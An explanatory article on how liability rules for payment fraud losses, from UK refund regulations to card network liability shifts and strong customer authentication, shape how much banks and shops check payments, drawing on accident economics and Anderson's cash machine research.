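# How liability for payment losses affects the checks on AI agents that pay and contract

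## Why the party that bears a loss decides how much is checked

Liability for payment losses is set by legal and contractual rules that determine who bears the loss when money goes to the wrong person. Depending on the payment and the fraud, that may be the payer, the payer's bank, the bank that received the money or a shop that took a stolen card. The rules compensate victims, and they also affect how carefully anyone checks a payment before it is sent. Checks cost money and annoy customers, so a company that will never bear the loss has little commercial reason to make them. The same problem now arises with AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as making payments and contracts, with little human intervention.

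Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the United Kingdom in 2025, in about 4.06 million cases, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. UK Finance is the banking industry's trade body, and the report argues that technology and telecoms companies should pay more towards the problem, so its counts deserve more trust than its conclusions about blame.

### The parties along one transfer

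Suppose a woman sees a holiday flat advertised on a social network and agrees to send a £1,000 deposit by bank transfer. She enters the owner's name and account details in her banking app. Her bank is the sending firm. (A "payment firm" here means any bank or other company that holds payment accounts or executes payments; the UK rules' term is "payment service provider".) The sending firm can confirm her identity with a password, a fingerprint or a one-time code. It can compare the name she entered with the name on the destination account, a service called confirmation of payee. It can also estimate how risky the payment looks, then show her a warning, phone her, delay the money or refuse to send it.

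The supposed owner of the flat has an account at the receiving firm, which has information the sending firm lacks. It checked somebody's identity when the account opened, and it can see whether deposits from strangers leave again within minutes.

Other companies had a chance to stop the scam earlier. The social network could have vetted the advertiser, and if the fraudster telephoned, a phone company carried the call. UK Finance attributes 66% of the scam cases in this category to online sources and 17% to telecoms. The online cases tend to involve smaller sums, so they account for only 32% of the money lost, compared with 28% for telecoms. These figures are based on what victims told their banks, and victims do not always know where a scam began.

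Branch staff can also check payments. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the police when they suspect fraud. In April 2025 a staff member called about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come back to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

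If a thief had got into the woman's account and sent the £1,000 himself, the payment would be unauthorised, meaning the account holder did not consent to it. If she sent the money herself for a flat that does not exist, she has fallen for an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a fraudster deceives the account holder into making the payment.

UK law treats payments made by a thief differently from payments the payer was tricked into making. Regulation 76 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 requires the payment firm to refund a payment that the payer did not authorise. If a card was lost or stolen, regulation 77 allows the firm to leave the payer with up to £35 of the loss, though generally not if the payer could not have noticed the theft in time. Authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the payer is tricked into sending money, come under a separate refund rule. That rule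 has been in force since October 2024 and splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms.

Unauthorised fraud is also more common than APP fraud, but the average loss is smaller. UK Finance counted £703.4 million of unauthorised losses in 2025 over 3.81 million cases, or roughly £184 a case. APP losses came to £576.4 million over about 248,000 cases, or roughly £2,300 a case.

Whether a payment is legally authorised depends on who gave the instruction, so a payment that results from deception can be either authorised or unauthorised. For example, criminals trick customers into revealing their one-time codes, then use the codes to load a stolen card into a digital wallet. The resulting payments are unauthorised, even though the victim was deceived just as the woman with the holiday flat was. Account providers have told Open Banking (2026), the body behind the UK's standards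 for access to bank accounts by other companies, that newer scams increasingly blur the distinction.

The distinction still matters to anyone designing checks. A fingerprint check may stop a thief, but it won't stop someone from paying for a flat that doesn't exist, because the person holding the phone really is the account holder.

### The two errors of a check

A stricter check usually misses fewer frauds but stops more genuine payments. Because genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, even a low rate of false alarms stops many of them. In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a check catches 30% of the frauds but wrongly stops 1% of the genuine payments. It catches 30 frauds, misses 70, and stops 999 genuine payments, about 33 for every fraud it catches.

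Liability rules determine who bears the loss from a missed fraud. A false alarm mostly burdens the customer who sits on hold and the payee who waits for the money, although the payment firm also has to staff the phone line and loses some business from people who give up. Verification friction is the combination of delays, questions, extra steps and wrongly stopped payments.

Friction is much harder to see than fraud. UK Finance reports that the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, and says that it has put hurdles in front of fraudsters "without creating friction for consumers". The 70p figure does not show that consumers were spared friction, because a bank that refused every payment would stop 100p in the £1.

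### A simple model of the decision to check

A payment firm can estimate the probability of fraud for each payment and apply a given check only when that probability is above some threshold. The firm's choice of threshold then determines how much it checks, and a short calculation shows how liability affects that choice. All figures in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
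|---|---|---|
| L | Value of the payment | £1,000 |
| p | Probability that the payment is fraudulent | varies |
| d | Fraction of frauds that the check catches | 30% |
| c | Firm's cost of running the check, per payment | 5p |
| k | Firm's loss from sales that friction drives away, per payment | 5p |
| h | Cost of customers' time, per payment | 20p |
| s | Firm's liability share, the fraction of the loss it must bear | 0 to 100% |

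The costs are averages over all the payments checked. An average of 20p for customers' time could mean that one customer in a hundred loses £20 worth of time and the rest lose none.

On average the check prevents a loss of p × d × L. Society as a whole gains from it when

p × d × L > c + k + h.

The firm saves only its own share of the loss, and it does not pay for its customers' time. It uses the check when

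s × p × d × L > c + k.

With the invented figures, d × L is £300 and the check costs 30p in total, so society should check any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds £0.30/£300, or 0.1%. The firm pays only 10p of that cost. If it bears the whole loss, it checks payments above 0.033%. If it bears half, it checks above 0.067%, and if it bears none, it never checks.

So in this example the fully liable firm checks too much. Payments with a fraud risk between 0.033% and 0.1% get a check that costs more than it saves, because 20p of the cost falls on customers and never enters the firm's sum. The two thresholds coincide when

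s = (c + k) / (c + k + h),

which here is 10p over 30p, or one third. The size of the payment, the quality of the check and the probability of fraud have all dropped out of this formula. What remains is the firm's part of the cost of checking.

The one-third share comes from made-up numbers, so it is not a recommendation. The formula is more useful because it gives different shares for different checks. If the receiving firm's software examines an account without any customer noticing, h is zero and the right liability share is 100%. If a telephone interview costs the firm 10p and the customer 90p, the right share is 10%. A single share set by law therefore cannot be right for both. A high share leads firms to do the right amount of unnoticed checking but too many interviews.

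UK Finance gives a ratio of card fraud to card turnover of 0.057 for 2025. This must be a percentage, since a plain fraction would put Britain's entire annual card spending at around £10 billion. The rate is therefore about 6p in every £100, which falls between the model's thresholds. But it is an average by value, it covers card payments that are generally far below £1,000, and it counts only fraud that got past existing checks. It therefore shows little more than that thresholds of a few hundredths of a per cent are not absurd.

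### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption, which concerns k, is that nobody else makes a sale that friction drives away. If the impatient customer moves to a rival bank instead, the first bank loses money but society does not, and k should come out of society's side of the comparison. With the figures above, society's threshold then falls to 0.083% and the matching liability share rises from one third to 40%. If customers are so impatient that k is 30p, and all of it goes to rivals, society's threshold is still 0.083%, but a firm bearing the entire loss checks only above 0.117%. Even full liability then produces too little checking. Whether firms compete on speed therefore matters as much as the liability share, and can reverse the finding that full liability leads to too much checking.

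The model also counts stolen money as a complete loss to society, giving no weight to the thief's gain, which most people would accept. It assumes that the firm knows p and d, cares only about average profit, and suffers no harm to its reputation when customers lose money. Because of that last assumption, a firm with no liability never checks in the model. A real bank might do some checking to protect its reputation.

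The value of d also depends on the type of scam. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine payee, such as a solicitor, from scams in which the victim pays the intended payee, who is dishonest. Confirmation of payee and on-screen warnings may help against redirection, but they do much less against a fake investment, since the name matches and the victim believes in the scheme. Redirection scams fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Some of those frauds began years earlier and only came to light in 2025, but losses are fairly clearly shifting towards frauds for which the familiar checks have a low d.

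Finally, the model covers only one decision by one firm and gives the customer no choices. Three ideas from the economics of accidents supply what the model leaves out.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American judge Richard Posner recalled in *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment* that before the 1960s, economists thought the only relevant question about accidents was how best to compensate victims. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi helped change this by asking which arrangement would minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions against them.

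The usual test for negligence in American law came from another judge, Learned Hand. Under it, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The test has the same form as society's inequality in the model and the same drawback, because a court must put a number on everything, including the value of customers' time.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the court decide only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, would bear the loss and make the comparison instead of the court. They also repeat a definition from Calabresi's 1970 book. If the loss fell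 on someone at random, the cheapest cost avoider would be whoever that person found it most worthwhile to bribe into behaving differently.

In the model, this determines whose share of liability to raise. The receiving firm might be able to freeze a week-old account full of strangers' deposits for a few pence, while the woman booking the flat would need an hour to investigate it. But Calabresi and Hirschoff concede that the party best able to judge the risk may not be the one best able to act on it, in which case somebody has to weigh one advantage against the other. This is common in payments, where, for example, a social network may know the most about an advertiser but only a payment firm can hold the money.

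When either of two parties could prevent a loss, both may take too little care. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents in which either party's precaution would be enough and neither knows what precautions cost the other. Neither can predict which of them a court will name as the cheapest avoider. Each also knows that its own care protects the other from liability but earns it nothing in return. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the resulting lack of care the "tragedy of common safety".

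Splitting a loss between two payment firms also weakens each firm's incentive to check. For example, a silent check that places no burden on customers is worthwhile for society when the risk exceeds 0.033%, but a firm that bears half the loss uses it only when the risk exceeds 0.067%, because half of the savings go to the other firm. When an AI agent is involved, a third company, the agent's supplier, could also bear a share of the loss.

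Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines for leaving out a precaution, payable whether or not an accident follows, because a firm then cannot hope that another's care will save it from the fine. They admit that they assume an ideal regulator, one that the industry cannot capture. The regulator must also know which precautions are worth having. *Optimal Deterrence and Accidents*, an article from the same tradition, favours compulsion where prevention is certainly worthwhile and, where that is uncertain, incentives for whoever is best suited to decide. Compulsion might suit comparing names on accounts, while incentives seem a better fit for deciding which of ten thousand odd-looking payments deserves a phone call.

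Splitting a loss can sometimes make sense, however. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) study losses that occur even though everyone took proper care. The usual worry that sharing weakens the incentive to be careful does not apply in the same way to these losses, because a careless party still bears the consequences. They find that a split can work better than an all-or-nothing rule under some conditions, for instance when the parties are similarly placed to reduce the risk. The two banks in a transfer come closer to meeting that condition than a bank and a pensioner do.

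### Care by both sides

The woman booking the flat could have telephoned the letting agency named in the advertisement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the call takes 60p worth of her time and cuts the probability of fraud from 0.2% to 0.1%. On a £1,000 payment that saves £1 on average, so she ought to call. If her bank will refund everything, she gains nothing by calling. If she would bear half the loss, she gains 50p, which is still not enough. If she would bear two thirds, she gains 67p, so she calls. Increasing the bank's share of the loss to encourage it to check therefore gives her less reason to check herself.

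Shavell (1980) worked out the general case in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, comparing the behaviour that different rules would produce. The effect of liability depends on what customers know. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the law hardly matters, because they will avoid the dirty ones. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that pays for a cleaner kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, so without liability it will not pay for one. Bank customers are surely like the less informed diners, since few could say which bank has the better fraud software. Their lack of information justifies the model's result that a firm with no liability never checks better than mere indifference to reputation does.

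Making the seller pay for everything fails when the customer's care also matters, because customers "would have no motive to take care". Shavell finds that for services whose customers misjudge the risk, only one of the rules he considers gives everyone the right incentives: the seller pays unless the customer was careless. In the example, the bank bears the entire loss if the woman made her call. If she skips the call, she saves 60p but faces an expected loss of £2, so she calls. The bank expects its customers to be careful and so to bear the full cost of any remaining fraud itself, which gives it a reason to prevent that fraud.

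The rule works only if it requires a reasonable amount of care from the customer. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe an injurer who could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and a victim who could prevent it for $50. If careless victims always lose their claim, the injurer can save the $5 and rely on the victim to spend the $50. Preventing the accident then costs $45 more than it should. A bank that could reject the claim of any customer who failed to investigate a payee would have the same incentive to leave prevention to the customer.

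Britain combines the two methods. The consumer organisation Which? explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that a payment firm may deduct a fee of £50 or £100 from a scam refund, unless the victim is vulnerable, and may refuse to refund a customer who was particularly careless. In the example, a £100 fee would make the phone call worth only 10p to the woman. Most of the incentive to take care would have to come from the risk of refusal, which depends on how strictly firms and those who review their decisions interpret carelessness.

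Under duty-based liability, a party bears a loss only if it failed to carry out a specified check. Shavell identifies two side effects of such a rule in his analysis of negligence. First, sellers who have met the standard don't pay for the remaining accidents, so their prices leave out those losses, and customers who underestimate the risk buy too much. Second, sellers neglect anything the standard omits, such as research into safety technology. Liability would give a bank that had completed every check on an official list no reason to invent a better check, which is a serious weakness when fraudsters change their methods every year.

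Shavell assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and, for the most part, that courts can tell who was careful. Neither assumption holds for small payments. An average unauthorised loss of £184 would not pay for much of an inquiry into whether someone was careless with a passcode.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The phrase comes from the insurance business, but liability rules can create the same effect without an insurance policy. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes the liability system as an implicit insurer for victims. A customer who expects a refund is in effect insured against fraud. So is a bank that can leave the loss with its customers, though people rarely describe the bank's position that way.

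In the model, moral hazard makes p depend on s. If full refunds made people slightly less careful, and the probability of fraud rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the expected loss on a £1,000 payment would rise by 20p. That equals the cost of customers' time in the earlier example, so even a small effect would matter. How much it matters depends on what the party paying the refund can observe. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses separately the care that an insurer can observe and the care that it cannot. A bank can record that a customer clicked past a warning, but it doesn't know whether she asked her brother about the flat. Leaving her with part of the loss gives her some reason to take the care that the bank cannot see, which is why insurers use an excess and presumably why the UK rules permit a fee.

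Moral hazard can make an honest customer careless, and it is easily confused with dishonesty. A customer who invents a scam to get a refund commits first-party fraud, which Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines as falsely claiming to have been a victim. Such fraud calls for a check on the claim, but a check on the payment is needed to guard against carelessness.

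UK evidence so far shows little sign of a large effect. In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the scam refund rules, reviewed their first 18 months, during which victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases the rules covered. PSR (2026) found "no indication of people being significantly less cautious". The regulator was assessing its own policy, and "significantly" does not rule out a rise as small as the one in the example. Still, the finding is believable for APP scams. A person who thinks she is paying for a real flat does not see the payment as a risk, and the prospect of a refund can change her behaviour only if it occurs to her that she might need one.

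## Card and cash machine fraud, 1990s to 2022

The first detailed evidence that loss rules affect security came from cash machines. Customers in Britain and the United States found "phantom withdrawals" on their statements that they were sure they had not made. Most of the machines used variants of one IBM design, but American and British banks had very different duties when a customer complained. The best-known account is Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, was an expert witness for the customers in a British group action. His later slides, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), describe the case as 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. The case gave him access to evidence that banks normally kept secret, but he was working for one side of the dispute.

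### Phantom withdrawals

In 1980 Dorothy Judd told a New York court that she had not made several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Citibank said she must have made them. The judge believed her and held that a bank could not rely on its computers being infallible, because that placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. According to Anderson, federal rules then made American banks refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud.

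British banks had no such duty. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

Anderson found that the real causes were mostly mundane. The 1994 version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* lists programming errors, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff. In Cambridge, about 4,000 people opened accounts every October, and the banks sent their cards and PINs to open pigeonholes in the colleges. One large London bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number, so a criminal could put someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and empty the other account.

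Anderson argued that the British position weakened security in two ways. Staff knew that the bank would dismiss complaints, so an employee who stole from a customer was unlikely to be caught. Branches also sent complainants away, so the banks had no central record of complaints to help them spot a pattern of fraud. One bank had not investigated any of its 150 to 200 disputed transactions. This became known only because the bank had a police constable prosecuted for disputing six withdrawals.

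The second effect is that a bank that never pays for fraud has little reason to find out how likely it is. The simple model of a bank's decision to check missed this because it assumed that the bank already knows. In June 1992 the responsible British minister put the error rate at no more than two transactions in three million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000.

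British bankers predicted a huge number of false claims if they had to refund everyone who complained. American banks had been under such a rule for over a decade, and Anderson reports that lying customers cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. That figure can include only the lies that banks recognised, but even a cost many times higher would not be ruinous.

### What the comparison can support

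British banks bore less of the loss than American ones, but Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) reports that they had bought more security equipment. They managed PINs inside hardware security modules, sealed devices that keep the secret keys away from programmers, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. If spending measured care, the British banks would seem to have been more careful.

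According to Anderson, British banks bought the modules to win disputes with customers. A bank could tell a court that none of its employees could have known the PIN, so the customer must have been at fault. American banks could not avoid refunds that way and saw little point in the modules. They installed cameras in high-risk areas such as New York, which show who took the money. On this account, liability affects the kind of check a bank chooses as well as the amount it spends.

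Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the spending gap still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that it was a case of moral hazard. Anderson and Moore later wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud", and that moral hazard appeared to be the reason. They give no fraud rates for the two countries alongside that claim. A British rate would have been hard to calculate because of how the banks treated complaints.

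The comparison is therefore much better evidence of the way liability affects security than of the size of the effect. Documents and testimony from inside British banks show that complaints went uninvestigated and staff thefts went unnoticed, and that evidence doesn't depend on the American comparison. But two countries differ in policing, courts and technology as well as in their refund rules. For example, Anderson thought card forgery was worst in Italy, where it cost almost 0.5% of cash machine turnover. Italian machines were generally disconnected from the banks' computers at weekends, so criminals could use several copies of one card before any bank noticed. Gonzalez and Trček have since simulated what happens when customers bear the burden of proof, but a simulation can only show that the argument is internally consistent.

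British banks conceded a £50 cap on customers' liability for disputed cash machine withdrawals and a new code of practice that put the burden of proof on the bank. This burden did very little for customers because, according to Anderson, the banks considered it met once they stated that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place.

### Chip and PIN

Shops had a different problem, because they had to pay for better security that would mainly save banks money. A magnetic strip holds fixed data, which a criminal can copy onto a blank card. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each payment, so data copied from one payment won't work for the next. The PIN gives some protection if a thief has the genuine card. Shops had to buy the new terminals, but the card issuer, meaning the customer's bank, bore most of the losses from counterfeit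 cards used in shops.

The card networks dealt with this through a liability shift, which put the loss on whichever side had failed to upgrade to chips. It took effect in Britain in January 2005, midway through the introduction of chip and PIN. If a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips, the loss moved from the issuer to the shop's bank, known as the acquirer, which would normally pass it on to the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal but the issuer had not put a chip on the card, the loss stayed with the issuer.

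This form of duty-based liability suited chip cards because the payment record shows whether the terminal read a chip, so nobody has to investigate whether the shop was careful. It also had the usual weakness of such rules, since a chip terminal does not stop a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website.

Most card fraud in Europe now involves remote payments, which are mostly online. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) found that these payments made up about 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud in 2024 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud accounted for 0.091% of remote card spending and 0.007% of other card spending. Some of this concentration is displacement, the move of fraud to payments that a rule does not cover, but the growth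 of online shopping would have attracted criminals even without chip cards.

Better cards could also make banks more confident in blaming customers. Norwegian banks had issued smartcards by the early 1990s and said publicly that they were certain nobody could take money without the genuine card and its PIN. A thief in Trondheim then took 18,000 kroner with a stolen card, although the card's limits should have capped withdrawals at 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to refund the rest.

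### 3-D Secure and the abandoned basket

When someone uses a stolen card number online, the cardholder disputes the payment, the issuer reverses it and the shop usually loses both the money and the goods. From the early 2000s, card networks offered online shops a way to avoid this loss, called 3-D Secure. The shop's website passes the buyer to the card issuer for a check before the payment goes through. Issuers originally asked for a password. They now more often send a code or ask for approval in a banking app, and they may approve a payment that looks safe without asking the buyer anything. If the issuer authenticates the buyer, the issuer generally bears the loss from any fraud instead of the shop.

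The shop loses some sales in exchange for this protection, because some genuine buyers give up when they meet an extra step. Most published estimates of how many give up come from companies that sell checkout software, which have an interest in a high number. Calculating how many of these buyers the shop could afford to lose is more useful.

Suppose a shop buys shoes for £80 and sells them for £100, and one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, which is close to the European rate for remote card payments. The shop loses £80 on a fraudulent order, or 8p when spread over all orders. It loses £20 in profit when a genuine buyer gives up. The check is worth using only if it drives away fewer than 0.4% of genuine buyers, or one in 250. If the shop buys the shoes for £95 and still sells them for £100, the limit rises to 1.9%, because it loses more on each fraud and less on each lost sale.

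Suppose the issuer earns 30p in fees on the £100 payment and bears the whole loss if the payment is fraudulent. It profits from approving the payment only if the probability of fraud is below about 0.3%. If the shop bore the loss instead, it would profit from sending the shoes at any probability below 20%. If an order had a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the shop would send the shoes but the issuer would decline the payment. Real issuers are less strict than this because they fear annoying good customers, who may also carry another bank's card.

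The liability shift gives the decision to the card issuer, which loses almost nothing when a sale falls through. Under this rule, a shop that can choose when to use 3-D Secure does best by using it only for doubtful orders.

### The refund rule for unauthorised payments

Card network rules divide losses between companies, while the Payment Services Regulations 2017 (the 2017 Regulations) govern what the customer gets back. Under regulation 76, the firm must refund an unauthorised payment as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The firm can withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports the suspicion.

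The firm may deduct £35 for a lost or stolen card, but a customer who acted fraudulently bears the whole loss. A customer who deliberately or through gross negligence failed to keep a card or its security details safe generally bears the whole loss too. The 2017 Regulations don't define gross negligence, but it means much more than an ordinary lapse.

That defence has exceptions. Unless she acted fraudulently, the customer bears no loss that occurs after she reports the card missing, and none from most purchases made at a distance, such as online. She also bears none if the law required strong customer authentication, a check with two independent proofs of identity, and her payment firm did not ask for it. Firms therefore have a good reason to carry out this check, because if they omit it they cannot make even a grossly careless customer bear the loss.

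The rules on proof nearly reverse the British practice of the early 1990s. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the firm must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by any technical fault. Even then, a record that someone used the card or code is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. Because of the word "necessarily", such a record may still persuade whoever decides the dispute. Larger businesses can also give up these protections in their contracts with payment firms, which will matter when companies let AI agents make payments.

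### Strong customer authentication

Strong customer authentication requires a payer to prove her identity with two independent factors of different kinds: something she knows, something she has or something she is. A password and an approval on her own phone would do. For remote payments, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay somebody else. The rule came from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. *Technical standards on strong customer authentication* (2020), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, sets out the details. The FCA gave firms until March 2022 to apply the rule to online card payments.

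Some shops had hoped to keep skipping the check by agreeing to bear the losses. Consult Hyperion's *SCA the end of merchant liability and other authentication factors* reports that the EBA rejected this reading of the directive. Previously, shops could weigh fraud losses against sales lost to abandoned baskets when deciding whether to use 3-D Secure. The new rule removed much of that choice, although the exemptions restored part of it.

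Under one exemption, a payment firm may skip the check on a remote payment that its software rates as low risk, provided that the firm's overall fraud rate is low enough. The EU standards set three bands for card payments, and the British standards use the same structure in pounds.

| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate at which the firm may skip the check |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
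| €500 | 0.01% |

A firm that handles €100 million of remote card payments in a quarter can thus have up to €60,000 of fraud and still exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud stays above that level for two quarters in a row, the limit falls to €100 and many more customers have to approve payments on their phones. Vixio's *EBA's Latest Q&As Offer Increased Clarity On PSD2 Implementation* explains that fraud discovered late still counts towards the quarter when the payment took place, so a firm can't improve its figures by finding fraud late.

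Firms that want fast payments normally check less, but the exemption gives them a reason to prevent fraud, because they qualify only if they keep fraud low. The cheapest way to do that is often with software that customers never notice. A firm close to a limit has a lot to gain from preventing one more fraud, while a firm far above every limit or comfortably below the lowest gains nothing extra.

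Either the payer's firm or the payee's firm can use an exemption, and the directive was unclear about whether that affected who paid for a fraud. According to CMS Law-Now (2021), the FCA proposed to adopt the European Commission's position that the payer's firm refunds the customer first, then can recover the money from the payee's firm if that firm used the exemption. The firm that uses an exemption for speed therefore bears the loss if fraud results, and it cannot rely on another firm to be careful.

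British policy has since moved further towards letting firms judge the risk. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document* (2026) reports that the payer's firm may now skip the check on a contactless payment in a shop if it reasonably considers the payment low risk.

### Fraud with and without the check

The EBA and ECB found that, within the EEA in 2024, card payments without strong customer authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment firm was outside the EEA, where the check may not be compulsory, the rate without it was three times as high by value.

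These ratios don't measure the effect of the check, because firms choose which payments to exempt and are supposed to choose safe ones. The true benefit could therefore be larger than the ratios suggest, but the figures also mix shop and online payments, which carry very different risks. Among bank transfers, those with strong authentication had more fraud than those without, which the EBA and ECB attribute to firms exempting safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

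Remote card payments that firms had exempted as low risk had a fraud rate of about 0.08% in the second half of 2024, more than twice the rate for all card payments and not far below the 0.091% for all remote card payments. Either the software is not very good at identifying safe payments or criminals have learned which payments it treats as safe. The EBA and ECB lean towards the second explanation and suggest that fraudsters target payments likely to qualify for common exemptions.

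Firms reported another 26% of remote card payments without the check as outside the rule. The EBA and ECB doubt that all of them were, and want further investigation. This category had the highest fraud rate, at 0.16% in the second half of 2024. A further 22% were payments that the shop starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. The customer proves her identity only when she sets up the agreement. The fraud rate for these payments was 0.12%.

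The evidence is good enough to conclude that authentication reduces card fraud, especially as criminals seem to prefer payments without it. It doesn't show whether the reduction was worth the inconvenience, because the EBA and ECB count frauds but not abandoned purchases.

The EBA and ECB figures on who bore the losses are reminiscent of the cash machine disputes. Customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in the EEA in 2024, despite a refund rule much like Britain's. In Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania they often bore more than 70%, while in Ireland payment firms bore over 80%. Because these countries have the same basic law but such different results, comparing them could test Anderson's argument far better than comparing Britain with America, if they reported their losses consistently, which the EBA and ECB doubt.

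Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers. Cases in which the payer was deceived accounted for 74% of the value of these transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The EBA and ECB suspect that some firms also refuse refunds by treating every payment that passed strong authentication, a check meant to protect customers, as one the customer authorised.

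## Scam losses move from victims to banks, 2008 to 2024

The refund rule for unauthorised payments did not cover customers whom a fraudster had tricked into sending the money themselves. Until 2019 most of these customers bore the whole loss, and by then a faster payment system had made the money much harder to recover.

British banks launched that system, Faster Payments, in 2008. It moves money between accounts at different banks almost instantly. Earlier transfers took about three days (Which?, 2016), giving victims time to raise the alarm and banks time to block the payment. By 2016 Faster Payments was carrying over 850 million single immediate payments a year.

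If payments had taken three days to go through, many victims would have raised the alarm in time. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reviewed 185 complaints about telephone scams. A fifth of the customers had alerted their bank within two hours, and more than three quarters within a day. But many banks were slow to act. Just over a third took more than 12 hours to contact the bank that held the fraudster's account, and 12% took more than three days or may never have done so. Victims of telephone scams tend to realise soon after the call. Someone who has put money into a fake investment may suspect nothing for months, so a slower payment system would not have helped them.

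### The super-complaint

In September 2016 Which? made a "super-complaint", a formal complaint about a whole market that certain consumer bodies can bring to a regulator. Which? argued that banks were much better placed than their customers to prevent APP scams, but did little about them because they bore none of the losses.

Three of the Ombudsman's cases show that refunds depended heavily on who gave the final instruction. In each, the victim tried to call the bank, but the fraudster had stayed on the line and answered instead. Mr H keyed in his PIN and handed his cards to a courier. Mrs E gave away enough information for the fraudster to enter her online account and take £5,600. Ms L transferred the money herself. The Ombudsman awarded full refunds to Mr H and Mrs E but nothing to Ms L, because her bank had followed her instruction.

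Banks had software that looked for unusual card spending, but for a transfer they confirmed only that the destination account existed. Customers could type in the payee's name, but banks didn't compare it with the name on the account. One couple paid £25,000 to a fraudster who had sent them a copy of their builder's invoice with new account details. The fraudster's bank told *The Guardian* that it did not report such scams to the police "because the bank is not the victim".

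Which? recognised that a single bank would not solve this alone, because a bank that looks for fraudsters among its own account holders pays for the search but mostly protects other banks' customers.

However, cards and transfers differ in more than their refund rules. A card network can vet shops and charge more to those with many disputes, while almost anyone can receive a transfer. The consumer group Which? also could not estimate total scam losses because it found no figures from the banks.

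Which? proposed two rules. Under Option A, a bank would refund every victim who had not been fraudulent or grossly negligent. Under Option B, a form of duty-based liability, the bank would refund a victim only if the bank had fallen short of a set standard for managing risk. Which? preferred Option A because it would give banks a lasting reason to improve their checks. Which? expected banks to respond by questioning a small number of risky payments, without slowing Faster Payments generally.

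The PSR replied in December 2016 by calling for "a concerted and co-ordinated industry-wide approach", as FinTech Futures' *PSR calls for crusade against payment scams* reported, but it did not make banks liable. It later concluded that it had no power to do so. Under the 2017 Regulations, a firm that sends money to the account number its customer entered has executed the payment correctly and owes no refund. The PSR's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021) explains that this provision, which came from EU law, stopped British public bodies from requiring refunds.

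### The voluntary code

The PSR instead set up a group of banks and consumer organisations to write a voluntary code, the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which took effect on 28 May 2019. Nine firms had joined by the end of that year. Together they handled more than 85% of Faster Payments transactions.

Members promised to look for signs of scams, warn customers who seemed to be at risk and stop criminals from collecting stolen money through their accounts. They also promised to refund victims by default and normally decide claims within 15 business days. The code covered only payments in pounds between UK accounts, made by individuals, very small businesses or small charities.

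A member could refuse a refund if the customer had ignored an effective warning, ignored a clear message that the payee's name did not match the account, had no reasonable basis for believing that the payee or the purchase was genuine, or been grossly negligent. It could also refuse to refund a business or charity that had broken its own rules for approving payments. None of these grounds applied to a customer whose circumstances made them vulnerable to the scam.

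These grounds were much broader than the gross negligence that a firm must show to refuse a refund for an unauthorised payment. But Foot Anstey's *The contingent reimbursement model* notes that the firm also had to show that the customer's failure materially affected whether the scam could be prevented. For example, a customer who lost money to a romance scam had not caused that loss by ignoring a warning about fake invoices.

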